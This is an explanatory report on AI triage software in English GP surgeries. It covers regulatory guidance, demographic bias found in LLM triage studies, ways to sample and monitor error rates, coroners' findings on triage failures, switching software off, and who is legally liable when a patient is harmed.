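The Care Quality Commission (CQC) inspects health services in England. The CQC's guidance on AI in general practice, *GP mythbuster 109*, tells surgeries to inform patients when the surgery uses AI and to let them object. It calls a non-digital route to care "essential". The guidance also covers other digital tools, so it applies even if a supplier's product only follows fixed rules.

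CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) goes further, with the principle that AI can "enhance, but not replace human decision making". Software that refuses a patient before anyone has read the request seems unlikely to meet that principle. CQC doesn't approve individual products, but its inspectors will look at how a surgery oversees its tools, including its audits and incident logs. A surgery that lets software redirect patients on its own should be ready to show what it checks and how often.

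A surgery could also meet the contract's wording on access while leaving patients no way to reach a person. The clause on contact requires a telephone route but not a human to answer it. If an AI receptionist takes the calls and a tablet at the front desk takes the walk-ins, all three routes lead to software. That would defeat the purpose of CQC's non-digital route. Digital Health's *CQC warns ‘digital by default’ could deepen NHS inequalities* (2025) reports that CQC wants "choice and flexibility" to remain central to digital access.

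### What a fair refusal contains

Suppose software redirects a woman with symptoms of a urinary infection. A fair message might read: "Our software suggests a pharmacist because you are 34, have had burning when you pass urine for two days, and said you are not pregnant and have no fever or pain in your side. No member of staff has read your request. If you get a fever, start vomiting or get pain in your side or back, phone us or 111 straight away. If any of this is wrong, or you want a person to decide, reply to this message or phone us, and a nurse will answer by 6.30pm today."

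Telling the patient that software made the decision lets her know that no person has checked for anything she left out. This notice also overlaps with what data protection law requires for automated decisions. The stated reason repeats the answers that led to the result, so she can correct them. For example, if she ticked "no" to fever because she hadn't taken her temperature, she can say so. "Based on your answers, a pharmacy is the best place for you" would give her nothing to check. Because an LLM's explanation may not be the real reason, software built on one should instead list the symptoms it recorded and let her confirm them.

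The route to a person has to be quicker than starting again. If "speak to someone" puts patients at the back of the phone queue, few will use it, and the surgery may wrongly assume that the rest agree with the software's decision. The nurse should also read the patient's own words, because a summary could repeat the software's mistake. A patient who is told to go to hospital now should go before questioning the advice.

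The surgery needs a record of the request, the answer, the reason, the software version and whether the patient asked for a person. The record should also show whether someone else wrote the request and whether the patient needs an interpreter or other help to communicate. Without those details, nobody can later check whether the software refuses some groups more often than others, or wrongly refuses them more often.

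### How mistakes come to fall on some patients more than others

Software can treat every form identically and still make more mistakes with some patients. One cause is wording. A red-flag filter that looks for set phrases can miss patients who describe the same symptom in other words. Language models can recognise more of these wordings, and Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage in Primary Care*, give the example of software recognising "feeling pressure in chest" as possible angina. But they warn that if developers tune a system mainly on data from younger, white or majority-language patients, it may underestimate the urgency of cases where people describe symptoms differently.

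Patients writing in a second language may leave out whatever they can't translate, such as whether a pain is sharp or cramping. An older person with a serious infection may be confused rather than feverish, and confused people fill in forms badly. Often a relative writes instead. A daughter can report that her father isn't eating, but she may not know that he has passed blood. If she answers "no" when asked about bleeding, the software may treat that as his answer. A form should ask who is writing and whether the patient is there to answer, and it should accept "don't know".

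Some forms are hard to use. Shaw and colleagues mention forms that time out, illogical questions, and difficulties for people with poor eyesight or limited use of their hands, and say even confident users struggle. In 2024, interviewers for Healthwatch Kent's *The Digital Front Door Project* spoke to 100 patients at four surgeries that had introduced Anima's online system. One patient's screen reader couldn't select a point on a scale of one to five. Others said the form crashed and sent them back to the start. A woman whose husband had severe sciatica felt they couldn't get across how bad it was. Of the 90 who rated booking through the system, 42 called it good and 30 poor. The interviewers probably missed many patients who had given up, since people who never got an appointment had less reason to be at a surgery.

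Past decisions are another source of unequal error. Records of who received care can be as misleading as the receptionists' labels that some classifiers learn from. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes an American algorithm that used health spending as a measure of illness. Less had been spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated the Black patients as lower risk. Triage software that treated past appointments as a sign of need would similarly underestimate the needs of patients who could never get through on the phone.

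### Changing only the patient's details

Researchers can look for bias by giving a model the same case twice and changing only who the patient is. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) did this with 9,346 pairs of cases based on records from a Boston emergency department. They swapped the patient's gender and first name in each pair, then asked five LLMs to assign each case an urgency level from one to five.

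The urgency level changed in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1-Nano and 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, with the other three models in between. These rates don't show whether men or women were rated less urgent more often. For every 100 pairs in which DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the man as less urgent, there were 215 in which it rated the woman as less urgent. For Gemini-3-Flash there were 134. Nemotron changed its answer most often, but its changes went slightly against men (92 for every 100), so it was mostly erratic rather than biased against women. Erratic ratings are also dangerous, but they need a different fix from biased ones.

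A model's answer can change even when nothing about the patient does. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) says researchers rarely compare this variation with the changes they see after altering a patient's details. Young and Matthews made that comparison for Gemini, whose answer changed 0.4% of the time when they repeated a case and 11.7% of the time when they swapped gender and name. When they removed name, age and gender from the cases, the rate of change fell to 0.5%, and the model's agreement with the hospital's ratings fell by only about 2%.

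A surgery can't copy that repair completely. Lower abdominal pain in a woman of 30 could be an ectopic pregnancy, so the software has to use her age and sex. It could still remove her name, address and ethnicity from the model's input unless a clinician had decided that they were needed for a particular question.

Aljohani and colleagues tested a wider range of details on 352 children's emergency visits. They added one phrase at a time, such as that the family needed an interpreter, had no insurance or lacked stable housing, and told the models to ignore such information. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, still changed its urgency level 16.0% of the time. Further training on triage cases reduced this to 5.3%. Larger models and models built for medicine were not consistently steadier. Not every change was unfair, because some phrases were neutral, such as "private vehicle", and any extra text might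 change a model's answer. But the result shows that telling a model to disregard a patient's background isn't enough.

Bias can also make a model treat a case as more urgent than it is. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Omar and colleagues in which nine LLMs assessed 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. The paper reports that the models sent patients labelled as Black or homeless to urgent care more often, with no clinical reason, and recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for others.

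*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an audit that checked changes in models' output against what happened to the patients. The audit found harmful changes when the case mentioned psychiatric history, frequent visits, homelessness, age or substance use, but not when it mentioned race, language or insurance. GP records often include psychiatric diagnoses and frequent visits, so a surgery should test what happens when its software can read them.

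All these experiments present the same clinical facts in fluent English whoever the patient is, which makes them weaker evidence about online forms. A note that says "needs an interpreter" is very different from a message the patient struggled to write. To test how a system handles such messages, a supplier would need people from different groups to describe the same illness in their own words.

### How a good average hides a bad result

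None of the four live primary care studies that Alamoudi and colleagues reviewed reported accuracy by patient group. Three recorded age and sex, and one of those also recorded ethnicity and type of insurance. None recorded language or disability, or measured how well patients could use digital tools, so nobody can later work out the accuracy for those groups.

An overall figure can conceal a great deal. Suppose 1,000 patients need same-day care, of whom 900 write English easily and 100 don't. The software under-triages 4% of the first group and 14% of the second:

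(900 × 0.04) + (100 × 0.14) = 36 + 14 = 50, or 5% overall.

A supplier could truthfully advertise an under-triage rate of 5%, even though patients in the smaller group are three and a half times as likely as the others to be under-triaged. They make up 10% of the patients but account for 28% of the errors.

An update could lower the overall rate while widening the gap between the two groups. If the rate fell to 3% in the larger group and rose to 18% in the smaller one, the overall rate would drop to 4.5%.

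An ordinary audit might not reveal this difference. If clinicians checked 200 of these patients at random, only about 20 would come from the smaller group. The clinicians would have roughly a one in five chance of finding no more than one error among those 20, which would make the group's error rate look like 5% or less. Checking 200 patients from each group would show the difference much more clearly, with about 8 errors expected in the larger group and 28 in the smaller. One surgery may not have 200 patients from the smaller group, in which case several would have to pool their results.

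In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi and colleagues suggest setting a limit in advance on the gap between groups in the share of urgent cases the software recognises, such as five percentage points. In this example the shares are 96% and 86%, so the software would fail. Having a clinician triage everyone in the smaller group would probably reduce the errors, but those patients would then wait while everyone else got an immediate answer. This is a reasonable temporary measure if the surgery sets a time limit for the check, but a poor substitute for fixing the software.

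### Whether the telephone was any fairer

Supporters of online triage can reply that the old system was unequal too. Phone queues shut out people who can't stay on hold, such as bus drivers at work, and receptionists vary in what they ask. Trained staff can also treat patients unequally. Young and Matthews cite research finding that American emergency departments gave Black patients less urgent ratings and longer waits than comparable white patients.

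Writing also suits some people better. A deaf patient can use a form without help, and someone with a stammer or a fear of phone calls may find it easier. A patient with limited English can take time over a translation, or use their own language if the software supports that language and someone has tested it. People may report symptoms in writing that they wouldn't mention at a reception desk, such as rectal bleeding. In the Kent interviews, one mother remembered spending hours redialling when her sons were small and said Anima had made it "a lot quicker".

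These are good reasons to add an online route, but not to weaken the others. The people who gain most from it may not be those who were worst off before. Alamoudi and colleagues cite a systematic review that found younger, richer and better-educated patients used online consultations more. Shaw and colleagues describe a "digital inverse care law", adapting an old observation that good medical care tends to be scarcest where people need it most.

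The government answers in the Department of Health and Social Care's *GP Contract* (2025) that more online requests mean quieter phone lines for those who need to call. That may well be true, but callers and app users share the same appointments. Suppose a surgery has 40 same-day slots and its software fills 15 of them overnight. Someone who phones at 8am may get through at once and still find that those 15 slots have gone to people who were no more ill.

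A surgery can prevent this by holding back appointments until the phones open, or by ranking requests from every route together before it allocates any. It should then compare how long equally urgent patients wait for an appointment when they ask by phone, online or in person. If callers wait longer, the phone line doesn't give them equal access.

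## Monitoring a live system and answering for its mistakes

A surgery that uses software to triage its patients needs several checks, including a comparison of waits by phone, online and in person. England has no national routine for these checks yet. Shaw and colleagues intend to propose a monitoring framework for AI triage as part of their evaluation. Until that framework is published, a surgery has to design its own checks or trust its supplier's.

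### Six checks, in order

| Check | How often | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians re-triage a random sample without seeing the software's answer | Weekly | Wrong urgency, given what the patient wrote | Facts the patient left out, and rare errors |
| Staff match requests to emergency visits, admissions and deaths within 48 hours, 7 days and 30 days | Monthly | Serious harm after a low-urgency answer | Patients who suffered at home and recovered |
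| Staff count patients who make contact again within 7 days | Weekly | People who got worse or found the answer useless | People who gave up or went elsewhere |
| Staff count their own overrides, up and down | Weekly | Errors somebody noticed | Errors in decisions nobody read |
| Staff count abandoned requests | Weekly | Questions that drive patients away | People who never opened the form |
| The surgery re-tests after any change | Each time | Faults that a new version or setting introduces | Faults the test cases don't cover |

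The clinicians who re-triage the sample should see the patient's own words and medical record, but not the software's summary or the appointment it booked. Otherwise automation bias will pull their ratings towards the software's. If a patient with abdominal pain didn't mention fainting, the clinicians will probably make the same mistake as the software. That mistake is more likely to show up in hospital records.

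A clinician should review every admission that occurs within 48 hours of a self-care or routine answer. Many admissions within 30 days will be unrelated to the request, so it is more useful to compare the overall 30-day rate with the rate among similar patients whom staff triaged.

Overrides are easy to misread. If staff stop changing the software's answers, it may have improved, or they may have stopped checking.

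Re-testing should cover changes to the software and to the service, such as a pharmacy closing on Saturdays. Past serious incidents make good test cases. Kenneth Cully, aged 82, bled to death in September 2025 after phoning 999 about a wound on his foot that wouldn't stop bleeding. His ambulance service later moved to NHS Pathways and asked whether the new system would recognise such a bleed. In the coroner's report, *Kenneth Cully*, Harris (2026) warned that Pathways had no question about whether bleeding was controlled. NHS England (2026) replied that Pathways asks about the amount of blood and whether it is soaking through a dressing, and would have put the call in category 2, as the old system did. That is only partly reassuring, because Harris found that the call should have been category 1 by the time Cully stopped responding, though upgrading it would not have saved him.

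### Six misses in 300

Suppose clinicians re-triage 300 randomly chosen decisions and find that the software under-triaged six patients. The estimated rate is 6 ÷ 300 = 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9% to 4.3% by Wilson's method, which suits small counts. For a group of practices receiving 10,000 requests a month, that is about 90 to 430 under-triaged patients a month.

The surgery should have set a ceiling before launch. With a ceiling of 3%, chosen here for illustration, the rule could be:

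| Misses in 300 | Where the interval lies | What the surgery does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | All below 3% | Carries on |
| 4 to 14 | On both sides of 3% | Has a clinician approve each decision before it takes effect, and samples more |
| 15 or more | All above 3% | Switches the software off |

After six misses, the software should therefore stop acting alone, although it could still make suggestions. If a sample of 1,200 also had a 2% miss rate, the top of the interval would fall just below 3% and unsupervised use could resume.

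This rule is strict, because software with a true miss rate of 1% would still produce four or more misses in about a third of samples of 300. A surgery that finds these false alarms too disruptive should take larger samples rather than raise the ceiling after seeing the results.

The count also doesn't show how serious each miss was. If one of the six patients had signs of a stroke and was given an appointment ten days away, the surgery should suspend that kind of decision the same day, until someone finds the cause. Even a very good national service would miss some emergencies, so it would need a separate limit on misses for each dangerous condition.

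### Why self-care needs the largest sample

Self-care answers need both review beforehand and the closest sampling because the patient may not see anyone afterwards who could notice a mistake.

Christine Clegg, a 79-year-old with dementia, fell from her bed in a care home. A carer told the 111 call handler that she had "put herself on the floor" and had a bump on her head. According to Robinson's *Christine Clegg* (2026), the handler followed the script for scratches, grazes and minor wounds, gave first aid advice and ended the call. The head injury script would have led to a clinician even if every answer had been reassuring. Clegg had a bleed around the brain, deteriorated over the next few days and died in hospital. The carer's account was misleading, but the minor wounds script also allowed a call about a head injury to end without a clinician's involvement.

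A simple random sample includes too few requests that end in self-care or a refusal. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 monthly requests end this way, and the software under-triages 3% of those 2,000. A random sample of 300 would contain about 60 requests from this group, with a 16% chance of including no under-triaged ones. If the surgery instead took 150 from this group and 150 from the rest, that chance would fall to 1%.

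The surgery must then weight the results. If five of the six misses came from the self-care group and one from the rest, the overall rate would be

(0.2 × 5/150) + (0.8 × 1/150) = 1.2%.

The rate in the self-care group would be 3.3%, and the upper end of the interval would be 7.6%. The surgery should apply its ceiling to that group separately. If a clinician already approves every self-care answer, the sample tests the clinician and the software together.

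### How Swedish staff make up for the software

These measures count errors, but staff also prevent many that don't appear in any statistics. For *Patient safety practices in an innovative digital landscape*, Gyberg, Nygren and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people at a public digital primary care service in Sweden that handles about 50,000 consultations a year. The service had tried three applications: one with AI-driven questions, one with fixed rules that adapted to the answers, and one with a static questionnaire. It soon withdrew one over safety concerns.

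Patients answered the software's questions and then booked a short video meeting with a doctor, nurse or psychologist, who finished the triage. Staff used the meeting to rephrase questions the patient had misunderstood. They couldn't always tell which words in the software's summary were the patient's own, and patients couldn't go back to correct an answer. Many staff preferred to read the medical record and ask the patient directly. One staff member objected to a question about whether patients thought they had Alzheimer's.

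Staff also spent time on problems unrelated to medicine. When the sound or picture failed, they phoned the patient, and some patients left and had to start again. Overcrowded health centres sent people online even though they needed a physical examination, so staff sent them back. Staff reported faults and met the developers, but often had to solve the same problems again.

The manager supplied the names of possible participants, and the study didn't measure harm, so it can't show how often these efforts succeeded. It does show that when unsupervised software books or refuses patients without a meeting, nobody is there to rephrase the question. Before removing such meetings, a surgery should spend a few weeks recording every correction staff make in them, including those too small to report as incidents.

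### What investigators and coroners have found

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates risks to patients in England without assigning blame. Its 2024 report *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* found that online forms had contributed to some safety incidents and that surgeries didn't always report them. A low number of incident reports is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe.

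One patient with a history of skin cancer sent a form about a new skin problem, and a GP made a non-urgent referral. When the problem got worse, the patient sent a second form that didn't mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff marked it as routine because they assumed the hospital was already following the patient up. Two weeks later a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer, and the patient needed complex surgery. The local investigator blamed several things, including the form's questions and how the form worked with the practice's other systems.

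HSSIB asked NHS England to evaluate the risks of these forms. According to HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England replied that it was already working on digital clinical safety. HSSIB announced its newest AI investigation in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026). The investigation concerns voice technology in hospitals, not triage.

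Coroners investigate unexplained and unnatural deaths. A coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must send a "prevention of future deaths" report to whoever could act, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. The coroner can't enforce any change (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, *FAQs Prevention of future deaths PFD report*, 2022). Only a small proportion of inquests lead to a report (NHS England, *action to prevent future deaths reports regulation 28*), so readers can learn of a fault from the reports but can't tell how common it is.

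Some of these faults are in the wording of the questions. Roman Barr, aged 22, had a severe asthma attack in December 2023. His lips were bluish. The call handler asked whether he was "a deathly colour", which his father, who had explained that Roman had darker skin, didn't understand. The family were told to expect a wait of several hours and drove him to hospital themselves. Lee (2026), in *Roman Barr*, found that clearer wording would probably have led to a category 1 response, normally expected within about ten minutes, and that an earlier ambulance would have prevented his death.

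At the time, the system required two positive answers for category 1, one of them about colour. It now requires only one, according to the Care Quality Commission (2026). NHS England (2026) dates the change to June 2025, 18 months after Barr died. An audit of whether handlers follow the script would not have found this fault.

Other deaths have involved no triage software. Allan Hamilton emailed his GP surgery about breathing difficulties on 14 November 2023. The surgery replied three days later to ask whether he still needed an appointment, and he was found dead of pneumonia two days after that. Mutch (2024) concluded that he would probably not have died when he did if a doctor had seen him on the 14th. The Pike Practice (2024) denied encouraging patients to use email and said that its triage of calls and online requests was clearly defined. A surgery that adds a new way for patients to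 contact it should check daily for unopened messages.

### Chloe Ellis: the right answer, which the hospital never saw

On 31 August 2024, Chloe Ellis used NHS 111 online to report chest pain, back pain and breathlessness. She also reported taking a contraceptive pill, which can raise the risk of blood clots. She had been using it for endometriosis since September 2023. The algorithm flagged a possible pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, and directed her to an emergency department without showing her the suspected diagnosis.

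Ellis went to Dewsbury District Hospital, where staff couldn't see the online assessment. They didn't ask what medicines she took, diagnosed a viral illness and sent her home. She collapsed on 3 September and died later that day. In *Chloe Ellis*, Longstaff (2025) found that she would probably have survived if staff had known about the pill, because they would have given her blood thinners and done tests that would have revealed the clot.

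The software triaged her correctly. Hospital staff failed to take an adequate history, and the workflow left the assessment in another computer system. The software's message also contributed, because it named no suspected condition that Ellis could repeat to the doctor. A study that scored only the disposition would have counted this case as a success.

It was unclear who was responsible for the missing connection. The inquest heard that the local commissioner, West Yorkshire Integrated Care Board, decided whether hospitals could see these assessments. But the board replied that NHS England commissioned 111 online, and that hospital trusts and their suppliers were responsible for adopting the new national standard for sharing the data (West Yorkshire Integrated Care Board, 2025). None of the board's emergency departments had access when Ellis died, but the board expected that they could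 have it by March 2026.

The opposite gap, between 111 and a patient's GP, appeared in the case of Mark Simpson, whose GP notes didn't record the content of a 111 call, according to Deka Chambers' *Coroner’s safety report sent to Secretary of State and Royal College* (2026). A surgery should therefore test whether the next clinician receives the patient's answers as well as the booking.

### Who answers for harm

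An inquest can't decide civil liability. To get compensation for negligence, a patient has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard and caused the injury.

The surgery or hospital is the most likely defendant. After *Darnley*, it would struggle to argue that it owed a patient no duty of care because no clinician was involved. Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence, but software is not an employee and can't be negligent. The patient would therefore probably argue that the surgery was careless in choosing the software, setting it up or ignoring a rising miss rate. In *Hughes v Rattan* (2022), the Court of Appeal held that a dental practice's owner owed NHS patients a duty that he could not delegate to the self-employed dentists who treated them. A court might reason similarly about a surgery that hands triage to a supplier.

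NHS Resolution runs the state-backed scheme that pays most negligence claims arising from NHS general practice. A surgery should ask NHS Resolution to confirm in writing that the scheme covers decisions made by unsupervised software.

The clinician named as responsible is accountable for their own work, including any failure to read the evidence before approving a safety case. Being named doesn't make them liable for every decision the software makes. A professional regulator could also investigate them.

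The manufacturer could be liable in negligence for poor design or testing. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a patient injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. But the Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and it's unclear whether that includes software delivered over the internet. In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 expressly covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

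A claim against the commissioner would usually be harder, because courts are reluctant to find a duty of care in decisions about how to spend public money. This could be different if a public body itself supplied the software, as NHS England does with NHS Pathways.

Contracts mostly decide how the surgery and supplier share the cost of mistakes. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can't use a contract term to exclude its liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, but a supplier can still negotiate who ultimately pays. Before signing, the surgery should look for a cap on what the supplier will repay and a clause that makes the surgery responsible for checking every output. That clause is no safeguard if the product is sold to remove the need for checking. The contract should also guarantee access to logs, notice before any model change and help with a recall.

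### What standard a court might apply

Courts generally set the standard of care according to the job, as in *Darnley*. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that a junior doctor had to meet the standard of the post he was filling, despite his inexperience. By analogy, a court could measure software that books from a list against an averagely competent receptionist, and software that assesses urgency against a competent triage nurse.

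But suppose software misses 1% of emergencies and nurses miss 5%, and the software misses one that almost any nurse would have caught. The patient would say that competent triage would have prevented the injury, and the surgery would say that it had reasonably chosen the safer system. The patient's argument is supported by the fact that a usually careful driver is still liable for one careless turn. However, the surgery didn't make the individual decision, so a court may look mainly at how it chose and supervised the software.

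Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts and that stands up to logical analysis. Widespread unsupervised use of such software would help a surgery's defence, unless the surgery had no evidence that the software was safe.

No English court appears to have ruled on who is liable when unsupervised triage software injures a patient, or on whether the standard of care should be a receptionist's, a nurse's or something new. Whether downloaded software is a product under the 1987 Act also appears to be undecided.

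### Switching off and finding the patients

A named clinician or their deputy should be able to stop the software from acting alone, and shouldn't have to ask the supplier first. When the surgery is closed at night, someone else, such as an on-call clinician, needs that power. If nobody has it, the software shouldn't make unsupervised decisions at night.

The online form has to stay open during core hours, so switching off the AI means sending requests to staff instead. The surgery can keep any fixed rule that tells patients with red flags to call 999, unless that rule is at fault. It also needs enough staff to handle the requests. A nurse told Gyberg and colleagues that after the Swedish service changed its triage system, bookings that had gone to nurses went to doctors, and staff had to ask doctors to take extra shifts at short notice. A surgery should rehearse the switch to staff on a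 busy Monday morning, before it has to do it for real.

Staff should then re-triage requests in this order:

1. Requests with no answer yet, starting with red flags, infants, pregnant patients and repeat contacts.
2. Recent self-care, pharmacy and refusal answers, because these patients may not be expecting to see anyone.
3. Appointments the software has booked but that haven't taken place, starting with those furthest away.

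At the practices with 10,000 requests a month, a fault that ran for a week would affect up to about 2,300 requests. Re-reading them all, at two minutes each, would take clinicians 78 hours. Re-reading only the self-care and refusal group would take about 16 hours. This is one reason to begin with that group once the unanswered requests are safe.

The surgery should save the logs before anyone installs a fix, so that the affected patients can be found. The supplier can identify which answers triggered the fault, search for everyone who gave those answers to the faulty version, and run their requests through the corrected version. A clinician should review each patient whose request the corrected version rates as more urgent. The surgery should also look for admissions and deaths, and check a sample of requests that the search didn't pick out, in case the supplier has misunderstood the fault.

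Anyone who may still be in danger needs a phone call that day rather than a message in the app that misdirected them. The caller should explain that software made the decision, say what was wrong with it and arrange care. If the mistake caused serious harm, the legal duty of candour requires the surgery to tell the patient (or the family, if the patient has died), apologise and follow up in writing. The surgery should also report the fault to the supplier and, if the software is a medical device, to the MHRA, because other surgeries may be running the same version.

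The software should restart with a clinician approving every decision. That check should end only when a new sample falls within the limit set before launch.
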